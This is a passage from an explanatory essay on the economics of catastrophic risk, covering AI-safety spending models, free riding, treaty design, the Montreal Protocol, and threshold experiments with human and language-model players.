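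Jones's representative person chooses for the whole population at once. If the same economy were split into equal blocs, each deciding alone and counting only its own losses, they would spend less. With two blocs, each acts as if the danger were half as large, so spending falls from 15.8 to 8.3 per cent of GDP. It falls to 3.8 per cent with three blocs and 0.6 per cent with four. With five or more, none spends anything and the risk stays at 1 per cent. Jones has this sort of outcome in mind when he calls the result without intervention "almost certainly Pareto inefficient", meaning that another arrangement could make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. He asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety research.

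### People not yet born

These results do not depend on concern for future generations. Jones's spending baseline gives future generations no weight. His cut-offs can also be interpreted as giving them none, because the formula uses only the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate. A planner who ignores everyone born later and discounts at 1 per cent a year would get the figures in the table.

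Leigh points out that unborn people have no part in markets or elections. Governments can still pass some of the cost of precautions on to later taxpayers by borrowing, but no one can ask those taxpayers what protection they want.

If a planner counts future people, the discount rate determines how much weight they get. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes a rate of 5 per cent a year as typical of macroeconomic models. At that rate, a benefit a hundred years away counts for less than 1 per cent of the same benefit today, compared with about 37 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. Some of this discounting reflects impatience, which many philosophers reject as a reason to care less about people born later. But a planner with no impatience should still discount somewhat, because future people might never exist.

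Growiec and Prettner consider two kinds of decision-maker. A selfish person discounts at his own death rate plus the rate of human extinction, since either would stop him from enjoying a postponed benefit. A family that cares equally about all its members needs to discount only for extinction, as long as births replace the members who die. They conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

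This could explain low spending on prevention without any free riding, but that depends on who is deciding and how prevention reduces the risk. Suppose safety work would cut the yearly risk of extinction by a tenth. For the selfish person, this cut becomes more valuable as the danger grows, until the yearly risk of extinction exceeds his own death rate. If he has 40 years left to live, his death rate is about 2.5 per cent a year, well above most estimates of extinction risk, so more danger should make him keener on prevention. For the family that discounts only for extinction, the same cut becomes less valuable as the danger grows. If safety work instead removes a fixed amount of risk, its value falls for both as the danger grows. Where greater danger does make prevention less valuable, both the planner and the individual want less protection, so this does not by itself create a gap between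 their choices.

The best level of risk for all generations is lower than the best level for people now alive, but how much lower varies enormously between models. The gap is large when the choice is when to launch AGI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* puts the best launch risk for all generations at about 1 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the living at the same rate of safety progress. The formulas differ only in the danger of waiting, which is the background risk of extinction for humanity as a whole and the ordinary death rate for the living. Starting from 50 per cent, it would take about 38 years to reach 1 per cent, compared with nine to reach 19 per cent, and a large share of the people now alive would die in the meantime.

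In Jones's spending model, counting as many future people as are alive today raises the optimal share of GDP spent on reducing risk from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent, but lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67 to 0.56 per cent. The change in risk is small because spending can remove at most half of the initial risk, and people alive today would already choose to remove two thirds of that half.

Concern about the future can even raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a *γ* of 2, Jones finds that discounting the future much less lowers the cut-off from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same. If AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises to about 91 per cent. The calculation holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts gives enormous weight to the additional people. Jones checks the result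 with a fixed number of births each year. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 per cent.

This argument would fail if couples had fewer children as lives grew longer and the population stayed the same size, because there would be no extra years of life in total. The argument also compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If the present generation waited, later generations could have both longer lives and a lower risk, so the 91 per cent figure is a poor guide to what they would want.

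### Whether richer societies buy more safety

The size of the future at stake depends on how the hazard rate changes. Ord's estimate corresponds to a rate of about 0.18 per cent a year. If that rate never changed, humanity could expect to last about another 550 years. For a population of constant size, this is only about 14 times the 40 years that people alive today can expect to live. If the rate fell towards zero, the future could be vastly longer, and the two optima could be much further apart.

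Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect such a fall. In their model, technology steadily raises both a society's potential consumption and the danger it faces. A planner can reduce the danger by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future is worth relatively little, so the planner adopts every technology and the hazard rate rises. As they get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less and survival matters more. Eventually the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Economists call a curve that rises and then falls like this a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution.

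The fall has to be fast enough. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if *γ* is above 1 and technology makes it possible to reduce the danger without reducing consumption below its earlier level. In a simulation with *γ* at 1.5, a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent today and a discount rate of 2 per cent, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the hazard rate peaks in about 25 years and that humanity has roughly a 65 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Even this planner, who chooses the best policy for everyone, accepts roughly a 35 per cent chance of catastrophe, partly because the planner discounts the future.

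One objection to the model is that it assumes coordinated policy, which is the point in question. Its planner spends on safety because he counts the whole value of civilisation. Suppose instead that ten equal countries each produce a tenth of the danger and count only a tenth of the loss. Each would set its policy as if civilisation were worth a tenth as much. With the simulation's other numbers unchanged, the hazard rate would start to fall about 80 years later than under the planner, and in the long run it would be about six times as high at any given date. By a rough calculation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would drop from 65 per cent to around 10 per cent.

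Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly ask whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more likely. They begin with a model without policy, in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If more advanced technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it eventually does, moving faster means spending less time at the dangerous levels. Stopping permanently at the present level would also end in catastrophe, because a constant hazard rate makes one certain given enough time. They conclude that acceleration typically raises total risk only if policy fails extremely badly or if acceleration is itself directly dangerous.

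The ten-country example is consistent with this. Free riding delays the fall in the hazard rate and leaves the rate higher, but does not change how fast it eventually falls. The reply therefore gives some support to growth even in a badly coordinated world, but does not show that such a world would be anywhere near the optimum.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster technological growth leads to catastrophe. Suppose that safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however quickly technology advances, and divide the danger by (1 + *t*)² after *t* years. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows faster than 1 + *t*, catastrophe becomes certain. Laws and treaties that take the same number of years to negotiate regardless of how fast technology advances would come close to this case.

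Their general argument is also weaker where the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If each new technology carries a one-off risk, introducing the same technologies sooner may leave the total risk unchanged, or raise it if rushing makes each introduction more dangerous. AI could well be such a technology, since Jones and Bostrom both model its main danger as a gamble that society takes when it deploys it.

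## Free riding on protection

In the ten-country example, a dollar spent on safety did the same good whichever country spent it, but many real protections work differently. A disease survives if even one country fails to eradicate it, while a single spacecraft may be able to deflect an asteroid for everyone. The size of the risk gap therefore depends on how separate efforts combine.

### Three ways of combining efforts

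In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules. If *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ are the efforts of *n* countries and *X* is the protection they all enjoy, the rules are:

- Sum of efforts: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest link: *X* = the smallest of *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ
- Best shot: *X* = the largest of *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ

He later described intermediate cases by ranking the efforts from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Equal weights produce the sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest effort produces the weakest-link case. Weights that fall gradually from the smallest effort to the largest suit dangers where the least careful country matters most but the others still help.

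Suppose a catastrophe would cost a large country $300 trillion and two small countries $100 trillion each. As before, its probability is 2 per cent without protection, and each $500 billion spent on protection cuts the remaining risk by about 63 per cent. The figures are invented, and the table leaves out equilibria in which countries choose at random.

| Rule | Equilibrium risk | Living people's optimum | Who pays in equilibrium |
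|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 0.17% | 0.10% | The large country, $1,242 billion |
| Weakest link | 0.5% to 2% | 0.30% | All three equally, at most $693 billion each |
| Best shot | 0.17% or 0.5% | 0.10% | The large country, $1,242 billion, or one small country, $693 billion |

If total protection is the sum of each country's efforts, the large country provides all of it and the small ones free ride, as in the earlier example with one high-stakes country.

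Under the best-shot rule the large country may again pay for everything. But in a worse equilibrium, one small country spends $693 billion and the large one spends nothing. The large country would like more protection, but it cannot add to its neighbour's effort. It would have to spend $1,242 billion on a better effort of its own, and cutting the risk from 0.5 to 0.17 per cent is worth only $1,000 billion to it.

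Under the weakest-link rule, a country gains nothing by spending more than the others, and a country that spends less lowers its own protection as well as theirs. Varian showed that equal countries could reach the optimum by themselves. But here the small countries will spend no more than $693 billion each, while a planner would have all three countries spend $949 billion each. Moving to the planner's level would save the large country about $345 billion and cost each small country about $55 billion, so the large country could make all three better off by paying each small country $100 billion to move.

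Mistrust is harder to fix. If each country expects the others to do nothing, none acts, and the risk stays at 2 per cent. Another problem is that countries may not know each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that when each party knows only its own costs, even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient.

Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) tested the three rules on people who chose one after another. Free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot, as the theory predicts. The Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) reports that people also contributed more under every rule than simple theory implies.

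### Greenhouse gases and infectious diseases

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), sorted global problems in much the same way, into "aggregate efforts", "weakest links" and "single best efforts". Greenhouse gases follow the sum rule, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett explains why countries still make some cuts alone. The first cuts cost almost nothing, so even a small benefit at home justifies them. Beyond those, they free ride as in the ten-country example. (Climate damage may also jump at a critical point, which changes the incentives.)

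Trade can make this worse. When a country restricts emissions alone, its industry's costs rise and some of the polluting production moves abroad, which economists call leakage. The country still pays the full cost of its cuts, but the added emissions abroad offset part of the benefit to the world.

Eradicating a disease is the clearest example of a weakest-link problem, because the disease can spread again from any country where it survives. Smallpox still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. Barrett reports estimates that eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world and took about $100 million of international aid over a decade. Rich countries had already eliminated smallpox at home, but they still gained because they could stop vaccinating. The United States alone saved $150 million a year, enough to cover all of the aid in eight months.

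Yet the campaign nearly failed, partly for lack of money. Governments had made only about a third of the aid compulsory, and voluntary contributions trickled in even when the virus survived only in the Horn of Africa. Barrett blames the shortfall less on free riding than on governments' failure to see how much they would gain.

Once every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one can end its own need for vaccination by eliminating it too. If what it saves on vaccination exceeds the cost of elimination, eradication is a stag hunt, and countries mainly need confidence that the others will do their part. If it doesn't, eradication is a prisoner's dilemma, and somebody has to pay the last country or put pressure on it. Barrett thinks smallpox was a stag hunt in which some poor countries could not afford their part.

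Surveillance also depends on the weakest country, because an outbreak that one government misses or hides can reach everyone else. Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 secret, and it spread around the world within weeks. At the time, the International Health Regulations required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. Governments later strengthened the rules, but Barrett judged that they still failed to supply the capacity to detect outbreaks.

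He expects a similar weakness in defences against bioterrorism. A country gets only a fraction of the global benefit from preventing the release of a pathogen, and it cannot count on other countries to prevent a release, so it will tend to spend less on prevention and more on vaccine stockpiles, which protect its own people.

### Asteroids and countries that act alone

Asteroid defence comes closest to the best-shot rule. Donations have paid for little of it. South Carolina Public Radio (2015) reported that an appeal by the former astronaut Ed Lu had raised only about $10 million. On the programme, the economist Alex Tabarrok blamed free riding.

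A large country may still find it worth paying for everyone. If a protection either exists in full or not at all, the condition is

*B*₁ > *C*

where *B*₁ is the benefit to the country that gains most and *C* is the whole cost. In *To Deflect Killer Asteroids, Humanity Must Work Together*, the former astronaut Rusty Schweickart puts the cost of a deflection mission at $500 million to $1 billion. Suppose an asteroid has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. At a VSL of $10 million, removing that danger would be worth about $340 billion to the United States, with some 340 million people, and about $400 million to Iceland, with about 400,000. The United States should pay for the mission even if nobody else contributes. Iceland should not, although everyone in the country is at risk.

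Olson concluded that small members of a group tend to free ride on large ones. Once the United States has decided to act, Iceland gains nothing by contributing. Most countries could not take over the job anyway. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) counts only five nations and the European Space Agency as able to launch interplanetary missions.

The history of asteroid defence mostly fits this pattern. A National Academy of Sciences report quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution described the United States as the only country with an active government programme to find and track dangerous objects. In 2022 NASA carried out the first full test of deflection when its DART spacecraft hit the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Europe's Hera probe set off two years later to inspect the result. According to the National Space Society's *Planetary Defense Library*,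 the US government also updated its planetary defence strategy in 2023. Leigh said in an Australian Treasury lecture that better detection has lowered the catastrophic risk from asteroids over recent decades.

But protection against asteroids is incomplete. Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by October 2022 astronomers had found only about 40 per cent of an estimated 25,000. The Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense*, which draws on a 2017 exercise, noted that no nation kept a rocket on alert for a rapid deflection mission. Free riding explains why Iceland doesn't pay for the telescopes, but it can't explain why the United States missed its own deadline if finishing the survey was worth the cost to Americans alone.

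The best-shot rule is also only an approximation. A mission can fail, so a second country's spacecraft may add protection. A push that is too weak could move the point of impact from one country to another, which gives other governments a reason to object to a mission they are not paying for. States have an advisory group to plan such missions, but the Outer Space Institute points out that it decides by consensus, so one member could obstruct its recommendations.

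The condition for acting alone also affects which dangers countries pay to reduce. Americans had enough to gain from polio vaccines to justify funding the research alone, and people everywhere now use the results. Tropical diseases rarely threaten rich countries, so no single country has a similar reason to pay. If the countries at risk would together gain more than the cost, they can still share it, as European governments did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN, but they have to agree on how much each will pay.

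### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet radiation, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in aerosols and refrigerators, destroy it. Protecting the ozone layer became one of the great successes of international cooperation, even though emissions from all countries add up, which should have made cooperation difficult.

The United States had a strong reason to act alone. Barrett cites figures from the US Environmental Protection Agency (1988) showing that halving American emissions would cost $21 billion and bring Americans $1,373 billion in benefits, even if no other country acted. The United States, Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden had already banned CFCs in aerosols in the late 1970s.

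Cuts by the United States alone would have been very profitable for the country, but they would mainly have postponed the damage. The agency expected half of the ozone to disappear by 2100 without controls, and 49 per cent if only the United States made cuts. With an international treaty, it expected a loss of about 1 per cent, and the benefit to Americans would rise to $3,575 billion at the same cost to them.

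The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1999. It also restricted members' trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. Suppose a country would save $3 billion by staying out, but would lose $5 billion in trade if every other country had joined, and proportionately less if only some had. It should then join if it expects more than 60 per cent of the others to join. The trade measures turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. To get membership past such a threshold, the treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

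The threat to restrict trade was credible because of leakage. If production was likely to move to countries outside the treaty, members were better off restricting trade with those countries than letting production move there. Amendments in 1990 added payments to cover the extra costs of complying for developing countries, which had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer.

It is hard to tell how much of the success came from this design. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) points out that CFCs had cheap substitutes, whereas replacing fossil fuels was far more expensive. The contrast with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no similar trade measures, therefore doesn't isolate the effect of those measures. Barrett agrees that the costs and benefits were unusually favourable. But he argues that members' incentive to cheat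 probably grew as they strengthened the treaty, because deeper cuts cost more, and that the trade measures allowed them to go further.

Trade measures don't always work. The international commission for Atlantic tuna has imposed restrictions on countries that break or ignore its rules, with limited effect. The commission had only about 35 members when Barrett wrote, so a restricted country could still sell its catch at home or to non-members.

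### Why treaties must enforce themselves

States have no government above them, so they can refuse to join a treaty and can often leave it later. Barrett (1999) notes that a system without a central authority may therefore be unable to sustain the efficient outcome.

A treaty has to be self-enforcing, which means that staying in and complying must be in each member's interest without any outside authority. Members usually need to threaten defectors with a punishment that outweighs the gains from free riding. The threat must also be credible, meaning that the other members would be better off carrying it out than not.

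Two countries can often keep each other from free riding. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes, each can threaten to resume polluting if the other does. The threat is credible if neither country wants to clean up alone. When many countries cooperate, abandoning the common effort to punish one defector also hurts all the countries that kept to the agreement. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, other countries went ahead without it. The problem is especially serious with catastrophic risks, because a country that relaxes its precautions to punish others also puts its own people in more danger.

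Lecture slides from Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2021) present a game of Barrett's that shows how little a treaty may achieve when this is the only punishment. Suppose each of ten countries can pay 1 to give every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. No country would pay alone, though each would gain 2 if all paid. Countries first decide whether to join a treaty, and the members then do whatever is best for them as a group. Three members would not pay, because each payment of 1 would bring them only 0.9 in total, but four would, because each payment would bring them 1.2.

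In equilibrium, exactly four countries join. Each member gains 0.2, and each outsider gains 1.2. A member that left would lose its 0.2, because the other three would stop contributing. An outsider's gain would fall from 1.2 to 0.5 if it joined. The treaty secures 8 of the 20 units of benefit that full cooperation would bring. With a hundred countries, still only four would join, and they would secure 4 per cent of the possible gain.

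### Bargaining and self-government

People often overcome free riding, which is the strongest reason to doubt that it is inevitable. Sometimes they strike the kind of bargain that the Coase theorem describes. Aid for smallpox eradication and payments under the Montreal Protocol resemble such bargains, since countries with a lot to gain paid others to cooperate.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many communities that manage shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals without a private owner or much help from the state. At Alanya in Turkey, for example, fishermen draw lots for fishing spots and rotate among them. A fisherman with a good spot that day will notice anyone else using it, and they will all have to deal with each other again next season.

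These successes depend partly on the ability to keep outsiders away. In the twentieth century, coastal states gained control of the fisheries within 200 miles of their shores, which gave them a reason to conserve fish that stay there. A country that lowers the risk of a pandemic cannot keep others from benefiting.

Having few parties also helps, and some catastrophic risks involve only a few. Only a handful of governments can send a mission to an asteroid. Climate change involves every country, but Anomaly observes that places as small as Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter, so the largest emitters could make most of the cuts. Eradicating a disease, however, requires every country where it survives to take part.

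States deal with each other repeatedly on trade and security as well as safety, so a government that cheats on one agreement can lose out on others. This deters cheating only if governments expect cooperation to continue, and Club de Madrid's *Governing Global Public Goods* (2026) warns that the post-war expectation of cooperation is "now being inverted". Repeated dealings also help only with precautions, which countries can reward year after year, because a penalty imposed after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

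Countries therefore need to be able to see each other's precautions, and treaty design can sometimes make this easier. Governments tried for decades to limit the oil that tankers released when they flushed their tanks at sea, but they could not monitor the discharges. In the 1970s they agreed instead to require separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could check the tanks in port, and ports could turn away ships without them. Barrett reports perfect compliance with the equipment rule. A treaty on dangerous pathogens could similarly require particular air filters and containment equipment, which inspectors could check much more easily than how careful the staff are day to day.

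## Catastrophe thresholds and the laboratory experiments

In the treaty game with ten countries, six stayed out because each would have lost more than it gained by joining. A catastrophe that strikes at a definite threshold could give them a reason to join, since a country would lose a great deal if its lack of effort took the world past that threshold. Barrett (2013) showed in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that whether this threat is strong enough to make countries cooperate depends mostly on whether they know where the threshold is.

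### When countries know the threshold

Suppose *N* countries cut their emissions. One country's cut is *q*, and the total is *Q*. Every unit, whoever cuts it, gives each country a benefit *b* by slowing gradual warming. Cutting *q* units costs a country *cq*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If the total falls short of a threshold *T*, every country also loses *L*. A country's payoff is therefore

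- *bQ* − *cq*²/2 if *Q* is at least *T*
- *bQ* − *cq*²/2 − *L* if *Q* is less than *T*

In Barrett's main example there are 20 countries, *b* and *c* are both 1, and *T* is 600, so each country must cut 30 units at a cost of 450. If the other 19 do so, the last one could cut just one unit, which is all that its own benefit from slower warming would justify. It would save 449.5 in costs and give up 29 in slower warming, a net gain of 420.5, but it would also trigger the catastrophe. If *L* is more than 420.5, each country does better to keep cutting 30 units as long as the others do.

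This is a stag hunt. If nobody else makes a serious effort, one country can't reach the threshold alone, so there is also an equilibrium in which the catastrophe happens. Barrett thinks treaties are well suited to this problem, because they only have to specify what each country must do, and the threat of catastrophe deters cheating.

However, the catastrophe deters defection only if *L* is above 420.5, whereas a planner would avoid it once *L* passed 50. Between those values, all the countries would prefer to stay on the safe side, but each would gain by defecting, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. This middle range exists only because the cuts also slow gradual warming. If *b* were zero, the planner and the lone defector would both weigh *L* against the same cost of 450, so the catastrophe would deter defection whenever it was worth avoiding.

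### When they don't

Now suppose nobody knows *T*. Let *F*(*Q*) be the probability that a total cut of *Q* is enough. A country's expected payoff becomes

*bQ* − *cq*²/2 − *L* × [1 − *F*(*Q*)]

and one more unit of cuts changes it by

*b* + *L* × *f*(*Q*) − *cq*

where *f*(*Q*) is the chance that this particular unit makes the difference. This is the step at which the prisoner's dilemma returns. With a known threshold, the whole of *L* depended on the last unit, but now only a small fraction of it does. A planner would multiply *b* + *L* × *f*(*Q*) by *N*, as in the earlier ten-country example, where risk also fell smoothly with spending.

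If *T* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 550 and 650, then *f*(*Q*) is 1/100 within that range. To remove the danger completely, each country has to cut 32.5 units, and the last of them costs 32.5. It will go that far only if 1 + *L*/100 is at least 32.5, which requires an *L* of at least 3,150. A planner would do it once *L* reached 78. (Barrett's table has 9,923 in place of 3,150, but his equation for a country's best choice implies the lower figure.)

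Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. A country that cares only about average outcomes replaces *L* with the expected loss, and the sharp drop at the threshold remains. Barrett's example is the millennium bug, where everyone knew the date but not how bad the damage would be.

Extreme aversion to ruin could in principle close the gap. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the worst outcomes are likely enough and people fear them enough, the expected benefit of cutting emissions is infinite. Barrett points out that every country should then do all it can, whatever the others do. But the argument assumes that utility has no lower limit, which implies that the value of a statistical life is infinite. That doesn't fit the risks people accept every day.

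### Six players and 120 euros

The best-known experiment on thresholds is older than Barrett's model. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each €40 (*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, 2008). In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to the others. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the condition. Ten groups played in each condition.

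An equal share of the target is €20. The table compares what a player would get on average if everyone paid that share with what they would get if nobody paid.

| Chance of losing the rest | If everyone pays €20 | If nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Of the 24 groups that missed the target, only the five in the 90 per cent condition clearly ran more risk than their members wanted. At 10 per cent, players were better off missing the target, and their only mistake was contributing anything towards it. At 50 per cent, the average payoffs were equal. A cautious player would have preferred a certain €20 to a coin flip for €40, but a less cautious one might not have.

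Milinski and colleagues report that those five groups missed the target only narrowly, so they wasted a lot of money. A group that fell €6 short, for example, would have €126 left and a 90 per cent chance of losing it, so it would keep €12.60 on average. Contributing another €6 would have let it keep €120 for certain.

In an equilibrium, each player makes the best of the others' choices. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that the game at 90 per cent has only two kinds of equilibrium in terms of players' total payments. Either nobody pays anything, or the group raises exactly €120 and nobody pays more than €36. A group that narrowly misses €120 is therefore not in equilibrium. Its members have mostly misjudged each other, perhaps because each hoped that someone else would fill the gap, as in Chicken.

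Barrett attributes the problem to the ban on talking, and calculates that a treaty would have solved it. If one of the six refused to sign, the other five would do best to commit €84 between them, which is just enough that the holdout would gain by paying the remaining €36. That would leave him with €4, compared with €20 if he signed, so he signs. This assumes that the five can bind themselves first. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a later experiment in which less formal communication also helped. Messages about mood and prospects kept cooperative players contributing when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on real free riders.

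The original experiment has two limitations. It had only ten groups per condition, so a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent could easily have produced five successes. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that the money raised by successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. Some players may therefore have been giving to a cause as well as insuring themselves. That later study repeated the 90 per cent condition, added groups whose members started with anything from €20 to €60, and found that the unequal groups divided the effort unfairly.

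### Uncertainty in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested Barrett's prediction on 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member. If the group bought too few, everyone lost €15. Before buying, each player announced a proposed group target and a pledge of chips to the whole group, neither of which was binding. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't mention climate change to the players.

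In one condition the players knew that the group needed 150 chips, and eight of the ten groups bought enough. In each of the other two, one member bought far fewer chips than pledged. In another condition the threshold was still 150, but a spinning wheel would set the loss somewhere between €10 and €20. All ten groups avoided the loss.

When the wheel set the threshold instead, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe. The tenth cut the probability of catastrophe to 93 per cent, but catastrophe still occurred. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, seven of the ten groups had no chance, and the lowest risk among the other three was 80 per cent.

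These groups did want more safety. If all ten members had bought all 20 chips, each would have gone home with €30, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any. But the last chip cost its buyer €1 and earned him only 20 cents, 5 cents from the ordinary payment and 15 cents because his chance of losing €15 fell by one percentage point. The other nine members would have gained €1.80 in total. On average, members bought fewer than eight of the 20 chips.

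Uncertainty about the threshold also changed how players used their announcements. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When it was uncertain, players proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, but 82 per cent bought less than they had pledged. They explained in a questionnaire that they had meant their proposals to encourage others. Barrett and Dannenberg see a resemblance to climate diplomacy, where governments agreed in 2009 to limit warming to 2°C and then pledged cuts too small to do so. The patterns are similar, but the cost of cutting emissions and pressure from voters could also have produced the gap in climate pledges.

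Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. They kept the average threshold at 150 chips and varied the range around it. If everyone else is buying enough to make the group completely safe, a player will do the same as long as

width of the range ≤ *L*/(cost of a chip − own benefit from it)

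With a loss of €15, a price of €1 and a benefit of 5 cents, the dividing line is 15.8 chips. The second column below gives a player's expected gain from buying one chip fewer than the group needs to be safe.

| Threshold (chips) | Gain from withholding one chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −€14.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
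| 145 to 155 | −€0.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.45 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the six groups that weren't certain to be safe still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe, but in the next two rows every group suffered it. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly and appear to come from the same groups, so only the middle three are new evidence. Those three are still a striking test of the theory, because it predicted where outcomes would change so sharply.

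Better science therefore helps cooperation only if it narrows the range past the dividing line. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that early warnings of climate tipping points will narrow it enough, because the signals are unreliable and tend to come late.

But the same formula also gives some grounds for optimism, because the dividing line moves out in proportion to the loss. If the players had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, it would have been at 105 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have left a safe equilibrium. The prospect of a terrible catastrophe might therefore keep countries cooperating despite considerable uncertainty, if each one bears enough of the loss and can reduce the risk cheaply enough. The experiments don't show whether any real danger meets these conditions.

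### Leaving something for the next group

The players in these games were protecting themselves, but *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) studied people who could only protect strangers who came after them. Each group of five, called a generation, received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50, the pool refilled for the next generation. If it took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance of another.

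A selfish player takes 20, because he gets nothing back from what he leaves. Most players, 68 per cent, took 10 or less, but this wasn't enough to save the pool. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four still had a pool to pass on, and no pool survived to the fourth generation.

Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote. Every member proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. Under this rule, all 20 pools survived to the end of their games.

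This comes close to a direct test of what people choose when one decision binds everyone. Part of the improvement came from the voting rule itself and required no change in behaviour. If each player independently has a 68 per cent chance of cooperating by taking exactly 10, and otherwise takes 20, a pool without voting survives only if all five cooperate, which happens about 15 per cent of the time. Under the median rule three cooperators are enough, and about 81 per cent of groups have at least three. The rest of the improvement came from a change in behaviour, as the share of cooperators rose to 88 per cent, which would give about 99 per cent of groups a cooperative majority. Hauser and colleagues suggest that people who want to leave something behind are more willing to do so when nobody else can take advantage of them.

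The vote had to bind everyone to sustain the pool. In another version, a vote among three members bound only those three, and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, only 1.5 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial rule, compared with 84 per cent under the full one. Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol.

The full vote stayed fairly effective when a later generation was less likely to exist, but was less effective when groups had to leave 70 units instead of 50. But everyone knew the exact threshold, so we can't tell whether voting would also have prevented catastrophe in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups. Even selfish members of those groups would have voted for safety, though, because a binding decision to buy all 20 chips made every member richer. Hauser and colleagues also find that more democratic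 countries have more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income and several other factors. That is much weaker evidence, because democracies differ from other countries in many ways the comparison can't account for.

### Language models as players

Huynh and colleagues had five commercial language models play the 120-euro game, with units instead of euros, at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 100 per cent. Each group consisted of six copies of the same model. Human groups had become more likely to reach the target as the risk rose, but most of the models hardly responded to the risk. Four of them contributed roughly 20 of their 40 units at every risk above zero, and the fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more.

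This was sensible at high risk, but at 10 per cent it left each player about 16 units worse off than paying nothing. Four of the five models paid even at zero risk. Most of them stopped paying, or paid much less, when the instructions stated that only the player's own money mattered. When asked separately, three models could usually say which strategy earned more at a given risk, but they kept paying the same amount.

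A small shortfall by one player could make a whole group miss the target. Qwen3-235B typically paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so groups of its copies reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it. When a Qwen player replaced one of the six Gemini players, groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because the other five paid exactly their share and nothing covered the sixth player's shortfall.

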